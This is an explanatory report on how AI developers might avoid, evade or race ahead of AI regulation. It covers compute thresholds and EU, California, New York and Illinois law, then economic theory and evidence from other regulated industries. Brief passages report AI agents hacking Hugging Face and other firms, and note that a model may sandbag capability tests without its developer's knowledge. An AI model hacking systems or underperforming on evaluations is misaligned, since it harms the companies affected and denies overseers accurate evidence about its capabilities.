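# How AI developers may evade, game or race ahead of restrictions, and which rules provoke this least

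## What triggers AI restrictions and how developers can respond

Since 2023, governments in the United States and Europe have attached legal duties to the most capable general-purpose AI models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude. Lawmakers worry that these models could help someone build a biological weapon, carry out cyberattacks, or escape their developer's control. Most of the duties are mild so far. Companies must publish a safety plan, report serious incidents, and identify themselves to the authorities. The European Union can also demand that a company withdraw a model from its market.

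Each of these laws applies only when a measurable condition, or trigger, is met. For instance, a model must have taken more than a set amount of computation to train, or a company must have earned more than a set revenue. Developers who see a rule coming can often change whether they meet its trigger. This matters more for stronger proposals such as pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast the most capable AI systems improve. If a government's preparations push developers to hide or rush their work, anyone designing the rules needs to know how much harm that does.

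### Enforcement capacity

Enforcement capacity means the legal powers, staff, data and technical means a government could use to restrict AI, whether or not it does. A town that has put up speed cameras but not yet sent out a fine has enforcement capacity. Some drivers who see the cameras will slow down, while others will take another road.

The EU's AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the office may request documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, require corrective measures, impose fines and, in serious cases, request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" with companies as its first tool of choice, and reserves the formal powers for cases that dialogue doesn't resolve.

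A regulator with the legal right to evaluate a model may still lack the engineers to do it well. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the policy group Pour Demain that found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

The European Commission's restraint may be ending. After AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, hacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face and three other firms, the Commission questioned the agents' developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, it was still assessing the replies as of 6 December 2026, and formal investigations could open that month. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported in October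 that lawyers disagree about whether the law covers this conduct at all.

Capacity can also take the form of routine administration. New York is setting up an office inside its Department of Financial Services that will keep a public list of large AI developers, collect their filings and charge them for its running costs. None of this is a restriction, but the list will show which developers a later restriction would cover, and the office may also write new reporting rules. A developer deciding where to build its next model has reason to consider both the list and the possible rules.

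### Training compute and the thresholds built on it

Most AI laws with a numerical trigger use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, roughly one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. People often confuse this total with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled.

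A rule of thumb gives the total for a typical language model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. A model with 100 billion parameters (10^11) and 10 trillion tokens of text (10^13) therefore needs about 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 operations (FLOP). Training the same model on 16 trillion tokens would take 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and 17 trillion would take 1.02 × 10^25, which is above the 10^25 threshold in EU law.

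*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that one Nvidia A100, an older AI chip rated at 312 trillion operations per second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, 10,000 such chips would need a little over five weeks to reach 10^25 FLOP and about a year to reach 10^26. Chips run below their rated speed in real training, though newer chips are much faster.

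A compute threshold is a legal line set at a given amount of training compute. Heim and Koessler argue for using these thresholds as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, and outsiders such as cloud companies can check it afterwards. They also think compute thresholds are fairly hard to evade, because with a given design and training method, less compute generally means a less capable model, so a company that trains a smaller model to escape the rule also reduces the risk. That argument weakens as training methods improve, and it depends on which operations count toward the threshold, since companies can fine-tune and reuse models after the main training run.

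Thresholds can also be revoked or vetoed, so a developer trying to predict future restrictions has to predict elections too. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to notify the government of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and President Trump revoked it on entering office. California's legislature passed SB 1047, which also had a compute threshold, but the governor vetoed it.

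### Four laws as of December 2026

| Law | Compute threshold | Revenue test | Maximum fine | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | None | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, powers to enforce them since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Over $500 million a year for the heavier duties | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
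| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Same as California | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 FLOP | Same as California | Same as New York | Filing from January 2027, safety frameworks and audits from January 2028 |

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of society-wide harm. Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold (Rijo 2026, *Explaining frontier model*). The provider must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties took effect a year before the Commission could enforce them. It gained the power to investigate, order corrections and impose fines on 2 August 2026 (Soares 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).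 The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* notes that the law binds any company offering a model in the EU, wherever the company is based, and that refusing a request for information is itself an offence.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets two tiers of duties for AI developers. A "frontier developer" is anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. Every frontier developer must publish a basic report when it releases a model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. A "large" frontier developer, one with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It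 must also send the state summaries of the risks from its own internal use of its models, by default every three months. The fines apply only to large developers, so a well-funded laboratory with few sales can cross the compute threshold and not be fined for failing to meet its duties.

New York copied California's definitions and added requirements. Governor Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, even in part, without a current disclosure statement on file. Operating without one costs $1,000 a day. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours.

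Illinois followed with an AI safety law on 6 July 2026, after its House passed the bill 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies the law's main new feature as a yearly audit by an independent third party. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly) gives auditors access to unredacted documents and forbids developers from tying an auditor's pay to the result.

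None of the three states has given its officials the power to order a dangerous model off the market. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) approves of this, arguing that the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. The penalties are also small. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, California's maximum fine is 0.2% of that revenue, compared with 3% or more under EU law. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and noted that it largely matched what the company already did. Developers seem to have little reason to go to much trouble to escape duties like these. A developer that did so would probably be more concerned about rules that could later be built on the same definitions and registers.

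### Four responses

A developer can avoid a restriction by staying below the threshold that triggers it. A company planning a training run of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP might stop at 9.5 × 10^25 and have no obligations under California's SB 53. This is called threshold gaming when the activity the law targets continues much as before. Brookings reports a worry that SB 53 creates this kind of regulatory cliff at both its revenue and compute thresholds.

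A developer can understate what its model is capable of. It might test whether the model can help with biological weapons using only a few plain prompts, when skilled testers with better tools would have drawn out far more. Drawing out a model's best performance is called elicitation, and deliberately underperforming on a test is called sandbagging. A model may also sandbag without its developer's knowledge.

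A company might respond by training in a country without such a law, or by keeping its best model for its own engineers, which is called internal deployment. Training elsewhere does little by itself to avoid the EU or New York law, because both also cover models that a company offers or operates in those places. Keeping a model in-house helps more, because all three state laws define "deploy" as giving a third party access. A purely internal model therefore needs no public release report, although large developers must still send confidential risk summaries.

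A developer can also release a model early. A company that expects stricter rules for new models from January might launch in December with half its safety tests unfinished, hoping the law will exempt products already on sale or give them more time to comply, which is known as grandfathering.

### Lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion

Tax lawyers distinguish avoidance from evasion, and the same distinction applies to AI restrictions. A developer avoids a duty by changing what it really does so that the duty never applies. It evades a duty that does apply by hiding that fact or lying about it. Training at 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP is avoidance, while training at 1.2 × 10^26 without disclosing it is evasion. Launching in December or leaving the New York market is lawful, but operating there without the required filing is not.

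The statutes block some of the simpler ways to avoid them. California and New York cover anyone who has started training a frontier model and "intends to use" enough compute, so a developer can have duties before its training run passes 10^26 operations. Illinois left those words out. All three states combine the revenue of companies under common control, so a developer cannot avoid the revenue threshold by putting its laboratory in a subsidiary with no sales.

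Understating a model's capability is the hardest case to judge under state law. All three states forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but excuse those that were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that tests a model's weapons capability for two days and publishes the low score has reported a true number, but it may still have misled people, depending on what it said the number meant and what its staff suspected. The laws also let each company define in its own framework which capability level counts as dangerous, so a company can set a lenient threshold before any testing.

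Better inspection will catch a developer that falsely reports its compute, but it won't stop one that truthfully reports an amount just under the threshold. Legislators have to change the rule to prevent that.

### Innocent explanations

All the conduct described above also happens for reasons that have nothing to do with law. The company whose run stops at 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP may have run short of chips or good data, wanted a smaller model that costs less to serve, or needed less compute than before. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites estimates that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling the training budget every nine months. On that estimate, the run would do the work of one four times its size from eighteen months earlier. Heim and Koessler add that improvements after the main run can be worth another 5 to 20 times the training compute.

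A modest test score may mean that the model is weak, or that the testers had only a week and a small budget. AI companies rush releases because their rivals do.

To tell motives apart, researchers need to compare the same firms before and after a rule, compare many products on either side of a threshold, or find internal documents that record why someone made a choice. Industries that sell thousands of regulated products provide enough data for statistical comparisons, but frontier AI does not. The research group Epoch AI, whose figures Rijo cites, counted 33 publicly disclosed models from 12 developers at or above 10^25 FLOP as of June 2025, and far fewer models lie above 10^26. With so few models, three or four training runs just below a threshold could be chance. The record also underrepresents successful evasion, which leaves little evidence.

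## What economic theory predicts when restrictions are expected

Economists have models of the separate choices an AI developer faces when it expects a restriction: how much to do under the rule, whether to break it, when to sell, what to reveal and how hard to race. Most come from work on subjects such as crime, oil and Soviet planning, and there is no standard model of the developer's whole situation.

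A single invented developer can illustrate most of them. Its dollar figures are also invented, and chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. The developer can choose among three sizes of training run for its next model. A run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP would earn $900 million after costs, one of 2 × 10^26 would earn $880 million, and one of 10^26 would earn $820 million. The law covers models that take more than 10^26 FLOP to train, so it doesn't cover the smallest run. The gains shrink as the run grows, with the first 10^26 FLOP above the threshold adding $60 million and the second adding only $20 million.

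### Fixed and graduated burdens

Suppose that every model above the line imposes the same fixed burden of audits, paperwork and delay on its developer, whatever the model's size. This burden cannot make the middle run better than the largest one, because it reduces the earnings from both equally. The developer therefore either trains at 3 × 10^26 or stops at the line to avoid the burden. Before the burden is subtracted, the largest run earns $80 million more than the run at the line, so the developer stops at the line once the burden exceeds $80 million.

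A graduated burden increases with how far a training run exceeds the threshold. At $30 million per 10^26 operations above the threshold, the developer pays $60 million for the largest run and $30 million for the middle run, so the middle run is its best choice.

| Training run | No rule | Fixed burden of $100m | $30m per 10^26 above the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^26 FLOP | $900m | $800m | $840m |
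| 2 × 10^26 FLOP | $880m | $780m | **$850m** |
| 10^26 FLOP | $820m | **$820m** | $820m |

If the government only wants smaller training runs, the fixed burden works better, since it cuts the run by two-thirds. But the law then no longer covers the developer, which has no duty to test the model or report incidents. The developer can regain some of the lost capability with better training methods or more work after the main run, and the regulator won't hear about it. Under the graduated burden, the developer trains a somewhat smaller model and the law still covers it.

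Fixed burdens most affect developers that would go only slightly over the line. A run of 1.1 × 10^26 might earn $8 million more than a run at the line, so a $10 million burden is enough to make the developer scale it back. The same burden makes no difference to a developer that wants 3 × 10^26. The result should be bunching, a cluster of runs just under the line with a gap above it, which economists have measured in other regulated industries. If the burden were instead $30 million per 10^26 above the line, the developer at 1.1 × 10^26 would owe $3 million and would go ahead.

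The cost of complying with most duties in current American state laws looks closer to fixed. A yearly audit or a published safety framework probably costs about the same for a model slightly over the threshold as for one three times over it.

### Hiding the run

The developer has another option, which is to train at 3 × 10^26 and not tell anyone. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, treats lawbreaking as an ordinary economic choice. People commit an offence if they expect to do better from it than from the best other use of their time and money. Becker writes the expected benefit as

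p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where p is the probability of conviction, f is the fine, Y is the income from the offence and U converts money into satisfaction. For a company that cares only about its average profit, this reduces to Y − p × f.

The developer earns $900 million from the hidden run and $820 million if it stops at the line, so it makes more by hiding whenever the expected fine, p × f, is below $80 million. A fine of $400 million deters it if the chance of detection is above 20%. A fine of $100 million deters it only if that chance is above 80%, and a fine of $50 million does not deter it even if detection is certain.

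The $80 million figure assumes that complying costs more than that. If the burden were only $5 million, the developer could train the full run openly and keep $895 million, and it would gain from hiding only if p × f were below $5 million. A fine of $1 million may therefore be adequate for a law that requires little, but it would achieve almost nothing if attached to a strict compute limit. Inspection and penalties have to increase as a restriction gets heavier. Graduated burdens also lower the expected fine needed. In the example, the best lawful option under the graduated burden is worth $850 million, so an expected fine of $50 million is enough.

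Becker's formula also implies that if offenders care only about the average penalty, the government can halve the probability of conviction, double the fine and deter just as much crime while spending less on investigators. Becker notes, though, that people with experience of the courts generally think a more certain conviction deters more than a harsher punishment. In his framework, that would mean offenders enjoy risk.

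Saving money on detection by raising fines has practical limits for AI companies. With a 1% chance of detection, the fine would have to be $8 billion to deter the hypothetical developer. Many companies could not pay that, and Becker suggests that judges and juries might refuse to convict when the punishment is extreme. A government that wants to enforce a costly restriction therefore needs a reasonable chance of finding violations.

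### Releasing before the rule arrives

Now suppose the developer has finished training and must decide when to launch. Releasing immediately, with half the safety tests undone, earns $700 million. Waiting until the tests are complete earns $900 million, unless a restriction arrives first, in which case the model earns only $300 million. If q is the chance of a restriction arriving first, waiting is worth

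900 − 600q

on average, in millions. That falls below $700 million when q is above one-third. A developer that puts the odds at 50% releases now, and the prospect of a safety rule has caused it to skip safety tests.

The advantage of releasing early depends entirely on grandfathering. If the restriction has a look-back, meaning it also applies to models already released, and takes the same $600 million from them, releasing now is worth 700 − 600q. That is $200 million less than waiting, whatever q is. A partial look-back can also be enough to discourage early release. If it takes $300 million from released models, releasing early is worth more than waiting only when the chance of restriction is above two-thirds. If it takes more than $400 million, waiting is better even when the restriction is certain. Developers have to know about the look-back before they release, because announcing it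 afterwards costs them money without changing their decision.

The German economist Hans-Werner Sinn made a similar argument about oil. Sinn (2008), in *Public policies against global warming*, considers the owner of an oil field, who can sell a barrel today and invest the profit, or leave it in the ground and hope for a higher price. The owner is indifferent when

interest rate = yearly price rise ÷ (price − extraction cost)

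An oil owner who can make $50 profit on a barrel now and earn 4% interest on it needs the price to rise by at least $2 a year to make waiting worthwhile. An owner who expects climate policy to hold the rise to $1 will pump now. So a plan to tighten climate policy gradually could speed up the burning of fossil fuel. Sinn calls this effect the green paradox (*The Green Paradox*, 2015).

The analogy with AI is imperfect because a barrel of oil can be sold only once, whereas a developer can keep selling the same model. Sinn's argument is also about resources that already exist, and an expected restriction may have the opposite effect on things that haven't been built yet. A study led by Nico Bauer modelled both effects. According to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Coal phase-out*, investors who expect a substantial carbon price stop investing in coal plants, and this outweighs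 the green paradox. The UN climate body's account of the study, *Paris Agreement Triggers Divestment from Coal*, adds that in the model they start pulling out ten years before the price takes effect, which cuts emissions by 5 to 20%. Bogmans, Pescatori and Prifti (2023), in *The Impact of Climate Policy on Oil and Gas Investment*, found that climate policy also led real oil and gas companies to invest less.

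A finished AI model is like an oil well that has already been drilled, and a planned data centre is like a coal plant that has not been built. The same expected restriction could therefore bring forward the launch of this year's model and reduce spending on the model after next. However, Bauer's result depends on generous assumptions. According to the research institute IISD, it assumes that governments can commit to strong policy years ahead, that the carbon price is the same in every region, and that investors believe policy announcements. AI developers, by contrast, currently face different laws in different places, and they have watched one president revoke another's compute threshold.

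### Understated capability and the ratchet effect

Soviet planners set a factory's next target partly from its latest output. A manager who beat the target by a wide margin got a bonus this year and a harder target next year, so a sensible manager beat it by only a little. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, describes the manager as weighing higher rewards now against more ambitious targets later.

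Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole work through a two-year version in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (1983). A factory has either high or low productivity. Its manager knows which, but the planner knows only the odds. In the first year the planner offers a payment plus a bonus for each unit produced, on terms just good enough for an unproductive factory to accept. A productive factory has lower costs, so it makes a profit on those terms. If it produces a lot, the planner learns that it is productive and offers second-year terms that leave it no profit. It may therefore do better by producing only as much as an unproductive factory in the first year, so that it can still make a profit in the second.

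Whether it does so depends on how much the second year matters and how different the two kinds of factory are. In an example that Freixas and colleagues solve, factories hide when they care a lot about the future and the two kinds differ little. When the difference is large, pretending means giving up too much profit today.

The theory also explains why an AI developer might understate its score on a test of dangerous capabilities, which here takes the place of output. Suppose a high score could lead to a tighter limit next year that would cost the developer $200 million. The developer could get a lower score by putting little effort into the test, but the unimpressive result would put off some customers and lose it $50 million in sales. It gains by understating if the chance that a high score leads to the tighter limit is more than one in four.

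That $50 million may be far too high for the capabilities regulators worry about most. Customers pay for a model that writes good software, but hardly any pay for help designing a pathogen, so a developer could advertise its coding scores and run a weak biology test at almost no commercial cost. Even a small chance of a tighter limit would then be reason enough to do so. A model just over a danger threshold is also easier to pass off as safe than one far above it, which is consistent with the finding about similar factories.

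The ratchet can also discourage developers from showing that they are good at safety. If a company shows that it can protect its models from theft cheaply and effectively, the government may require that level of protection from then on. Freixas and colleagues mention related work on car emissions, where a manufacturer's performance informs the standards it will face later.

They also show that the planner would always do at least as well by committing in advance to how the terms will change. If the planner has promised to ignore this year's output when setting next year's terms, the factory has no reason to hide anything. But they doubt that governments can keep such promises, since officials can change the terms at will, their successors may not feel bound, and new information keeps arriving. The difficulty is worse with AI, because officials test models in order to act on alarming results,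 and a promise not to act would defeat the purpose. Officials could instead promise to follow a published schedule of which results bring which duties, so that a developer at least knows what a high score would lead to.

Competition weakens the ratchet effect in some settings. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) reports experiments in which workers could hide how productive they were from employers. Such hiding was common, but competition in the labour market nearly eliminated it. This probably doesn't help with AI regulation, because a worker can take a proven talent to another employer, while a developer that wants to sell in Europe has to deal with the European regulator. The nearest equivalent to changing employers would be moving to a more lenient country.

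### Racing between developers

So far the developer has had no rivals. Suppose a competitor would take $150 million of sales while the developer finishes its tests. Waiting then earns $750 million if no restriction is imposed, and releasing now is more profitable when the chance of a restriction is above one-ninth, compared with one-third without the competitor.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the best-known model of racing in AI, describes several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety precautions s, from 0 to 1. Precautions slow it down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins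 and its AI works, where e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing.

When every team knows every other team's capability, the leading team chooses

s = Δ / e

up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team. The reason is that the second team can overtake only by setting its precautions lower than the leader's by slightly more than Δ. It would then succeed with a probability of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s × (1 − e). These are equal when s = Δ/e. With any more precautions than that, the leader would tempt the second team into gambling.

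With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6 and the chance of disaster is 40%. If the lead is half as big, the safety level drops to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises to 70%.

Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that teams take more risks when they know more about capabilities. In one case, two teams have maximum enmity, and capabilities vary over as wide a range as precautions do. The chance of disaster is 50% if neither team knows any capability, even its own, and 67% if both teams know both capabilities. With five teams, the chances are 80% and 83%.

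The model has no regulator, and the effect of adding one depends on which teams it can restrict. A minimum level of precautions that binds every team makes the race safer, because no team can then win by going below it. A rule that slows only the leader shrinks its lead. If the rule halves a lead of 0.3 and doesn't set the leader's precautions, the leader cuts them from 0.6 to 0.3. This could happen if one country restricts the leading company and the second-placed company is in another country. Slowing only the followers would have the opposite effect. A compute limit that all the leading teams can reach might also narrow the gaps between them, which would reduce precautions in the same way.

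The finding about information is a weak argument against laws that require developers to publish test results. Rivals could learn from the results how close the race is, but the calculation leaves out everything a regulator or customer could do with the results, and real developers already know a lot about each other from products on sale. Confidential reports to a regulator would also avoid the problem.

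Models also differ in who they assume a disaster would hurt. In the Armstrong model, a team that cuts precautions to win raises the chance of a disaster that hurts itself too, which restrains it somewhat. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that players race to deploy as if the risk weren't there, however large the catastrophe, because a company that expects a rival to deploy anyway faces much the same catastrophe whether or not it holds back. By contrast, *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which unsafe developers advance faster but bear the risk of a setback themselves. If *Strategic Preemption* is closer to the truth, warnings about catastrophe won't restrain developers much. A fine or loss of market access could, because it falls only on the company that broke the rule.

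Governments or companies could also make losing the race less harmful to the loser. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the Armstrong model with a promise by developers to share extremely large profits. Sharing profits works like lower enmity because it makes second place worth more.

### Voluntary restraint under a threat

Other economists expect nearly the opposite, that a firm that fears regulation will clean up to prevent it. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, start from the fact that getting a law passed is expensive for the people who want it, because they have to organise, lobby and pay for campaigns. If firms voluntarily do enough of what these people want, campaigning for the rest may no longer be worth the expense.

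Suppose a restriction would cost a developer $100 million. Campaigners think it would be worth $60 million to the public, and getting it passed would cost them $40 million, so they decide to campaign for a net gain of $20 million. The developer then spends $30 million on voluntary testing and security, which gives the campaigners $25 million of the benefit they wanted. A law would now add only $35 million, less than the cost of the campaign, so they drop it. The developer saves $70 million, and the campaigners are $5 million better off than if they had got the law passed.

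This effect is stronger once enforcement capacity exists, because a new restriction then takes much less political effort. If the campaigners' cost falls from $40 million to $10 million, the developer has to provide more than $50 million of the $60 million benefit to keep them from acting. Developers should therefore restrain themselves more when a government is visibly ready to regulate. Maxwell and colleagues report some evidence from toxic chemicals, where firms cut their releases more when the threat of regulation grew.

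But developers in this theory restrain themselves only as much as it takes to stop the law. If campaigning is very expensive, that amount is zero. They also concentrate on what campaigners can observe, which might be a published safety policy more than the amount of testing behind it. Lyon and Maxwell (2012) found in *Self-Regulation, Negotiated Agreements and Social Welfare* that when firms and governments have several kinds of voluntary agreement available, the results depend critically on who moves first and who has more bargaining power.

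The ratchet effect is a more direct objection. The same $30 million of voluntary testing could persuade legislators that a law is unnecessary, or that complying with one would be cheap. A developer that expects the second reaction will not volunteer anything. Maxwell's account fits better when passing a law is slow and costly, because then legislators can't easily act on what they have learned. The ratchet is more of a danger when an agency can tighten its rules every year by itself.

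### Silence as bad news

Another theory is that developers will reveal unflattering test results even when no law requires it. It comes from work on sellers who know more about their products than buyers do, in particular *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981). In Milgrom's version, buyers expect any information a salesman withholds to be unfavourable to the product.

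Suppose four developers test their models for dangerous capabilities on a scale from 0 to 3, and the models score 0, 1, 2 and 3. The regulator imposes restrictions that cost a developer $100 million per point, and has to guess the score of any developer that stays silent. If all four are silent, it guesses the average, 1.5, and each pays $150 million. The developer at 0 therefore publishes its result and pays nothing. The average of the other three is 2, so the developer at 1 publishes to pay $100 million instead of $200 million. The average of the remaining two is 2.5, so the developer at 2 publishes as well. Only the developer at 3 is still silent, so the regulator knows its score. Economists call this process unravelling.

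The argument depends on developers being unable to publish false results, which the state laws against misleading statements go some way towards ensuring. The regulator also has to know that a silent developer has results to hide, and *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* identifies this as a key assumption. Suppose half of a large group of developers have never run the test and the regulator can't tell which half, so a silent developer may have no results to hide. If the models are spread evenly over the four levels, the regulator's best guess of a silent developer's level is about 1.8. Developers at levels 2 and 3 then stay silent and pay about $183 million each, a saving of $117 million for each developer at level 3.

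A duty to publish every result does not fully solve this, because a developer can choose not to test. If the regulator treats a developer without results as a typical case, the developer does no worse on average by skipping the test, and it saves the cost of the test. The law therefore has to require testing too, as the EU's does for models above its threshold.

Even then, unravelling discourages developers from withholding results, but not from testing weakly. It would expose a developer that barely tested only if the regulator were as suspicious of missing details about the test as of a missing score, and assumed that a developer which doesn't say how hard it tried did not try very hard. Regulators can only do this if they know what a thorough test looks like.

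### When restraint changes the odds

The models of early release and of voluntary restraint both assume that developers face a possible restriction, but they predict opposite behaviour. This is mainly because their assumptions differ about whether a developer's own conduct affects the chance of a restriction.

The timing example assumed a fixed 50% chance of restriction, at which releasing now earned $700 million and waiting earned $600 million on average. Now suppose that officials would be less inclined to act if developers finished their safety tests, and that the chance would fall to 20%. Waiting is then worth $780 million, so the developer waits. The government has achieved this by making the restriction less likely for developers that finish their tests, without making it any less strict.

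This gets harder with several developers, since legislators usually respond to the industry as a whole. Suppose five identical developers have equal influence, and each one that waits lowers the chance of restrictions by 6 percentage points. A developer that waits alone faces a 44% chance and expects $636 million, so it would rather release. If all five wait, they expect $780 million each. A developer gains by waiting only if at least two others also wait. It is therefore stable for all five to wait and also for all five to release, and which occurs depends on what the companies expect of each other. An agreement to wait might be enough if each company could check that the others were keeping to it.

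Officials also have to be able to see the restraint and willing to reward it. If restraint doesn't affect their decision, the chance of a restriction stays at 50% and all five developers release early. A look-back would still stop them, because they would then do better by waiting, however likely the restriction was.

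## What firms did in other regulated industries

Economists and historians have checked several of these predictions against what firms, landowners and one government did. The evidence is strongest for bunching, because tax offices and stock market regulators hold records on thousands of firms. The evidence for cheating and secrecy comes mostly from single cases that somebody happened to uncover.

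### French firms at 50 employees

For decades, a French firm that reached 50 employees had to set up a works council (an elected body of staff representatives with its own budget), form a health and safety committee and share some of its profits with its workers. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen's *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016) counted French firms by size in tax records from 1995 to 2007. The number of firms normally falls smoothly as size increases, but in France it bulged just below 50 employees and then dropped sharply. American data show no such bulge.

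Firms with 49 employees were also unusually likely to stay at that size. About 12% of them had exactly 49 again a year later, compared with 4% of those with 47 and 2% of those with 52. Garicano and colleagues fitted an economic model to the numbers and estimated that firms that would otherwise have had 50 to 58 employees stayed at 49. For a firm that wanted about 59, the rules would cost roughly €14,000 a year, about as much as it would gain from growing, so it might choose either size.

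Some firms with just under 50 employees expanded without hiring a fiftieth person, which is close to threshold gaming. Investment per worker jumped just under the threshold, and the average employee there worked about 1,710 hours a year, compared with the 1,650 predicted from the trend in other firms.

In the model, the burden of the rules is equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour, and the French economy loses 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. These are large estimates to draw from a bulge in a graph, and they assume that the bulge is real. Garicano and colleagues doubted that firms were lying about their headcounts, because employers risked heavy fines and prison, and France had about one inspector for every 100 firms with ten or more employees.

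Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, showed that many firms were lying about their size. They rebuilt each firm's headcount from social security records, which list every employee and are hard to falsify, and compared it with the number on the firm's tax return. The peak at 49 employees disappeared in the rebuilt numbers. About half of firms well below the 50-employee threshold understated their size, mostly through sloppy counting, but the share rose to about 70% near the threshold. The amounts they left out are stronger evidence that firms did this deliberately. Firms with 50 employees were especially likely to leave out exactly one, firms with 51 to leave out two, and the pattern continued in firms more than 20 employees over the threshold.

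Understating their headcount let firms avoid setting up a works council. The share of firms with a council jumped from about 25% to 60% when the declared headcount reached 50, but didn't jump when the real headcount reached 50. Tax officials had no use for the headcount, so they didn't check it, and there were almost no penalties. Labour inspectors could have checked, but Askenazy and colleagues found no sign that they did in thousands of pages of inspection reports. Unions and employees had only the published figure to rely on.

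Even when a firm counted its employees honestly, the count could be contested for years. In one dispute over profit-sharing, the works council's auditor found that the firm had 50.31 employees in November 2004, and the employer's auditor found 49.98. France's highest civil court settled the matter in June 2017.

If firms were mostly hiding staff, the cost to the economy is probably smaller than 3.4% of GDP, because the hidden staff were still working. Firms that declared 49 employees didn't grow more slowly than firms that declared 50 or more, but Askenazy and colleagues are cautious about this result. Firms that understated their size had been growing faster beforehand, so the comparison can't establish how the rules affected them. A firm that lies to avoid a rule also presumably finds the rule costly.

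A French government analysis of more recent years, *Comment se comportent les entreprises à l’approche des seuils d’effectif ?* (Mikayelyan, Moura and Zbalah, 2025), found 1,213 firms with 49 employees and only 537 with 50 in tax returns for 2018, but again no pile-up in payroll data. It also found a broader, modest surplus of around 4,400 firms with 30 to 49 employees, which could mean that the threshold discourages growth well before firms reach it. That surplus is measured against a straight line that firm sizes are assumed to follow, so something other than the threshold may explain it. The analysis found no sign that firms near the threshold were splitting into subsidiaries, replacing workers with machines or taking on apprentices who don't count towards it.

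The gap in the tax returns has been narrowing. In 2017 there were 0.38 firms with 50 or 51 employees for each firm with 48 or 49, and by 2022 there were 0.52. Since 2020, a French firm has had to stay over a threshold for five years in a row before the duties apply, so it has less reason to worry about hiring one more person. But the gap began to narrow before that, and Mikayelyan and colleagues suggest a second cause. Since 2018 the social security agencies have sent each firm an official count of its staff, and a firm may be less inclined to report 49 employees when the official count is higher.

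### American companies and the value of their shares

Misreporting a number is much harder when the stock market sets it. In the United States, several disclosure and auditing rules depend on a company's public float, the market value of the shares held by outside investors. Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2022), in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, collected the floats that listed companies reported from 1994 to 2018. They studied thresholds at $25 million, $75 million and $700 million, each of which applied in only some of those years, so they could compare the same threshold with and without a rule.

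Companies bunched below all three thresholds while the rules applied, but not in other years. They also did not bunch at three arbitrary amounts that no rule used. In the 2022 draft, the largest company that found it worth shrinking would otherwise have had a float of $27 million at the first threshold (8% above it), $95 million at the second (27% above) and $838 million at the third (20% above).

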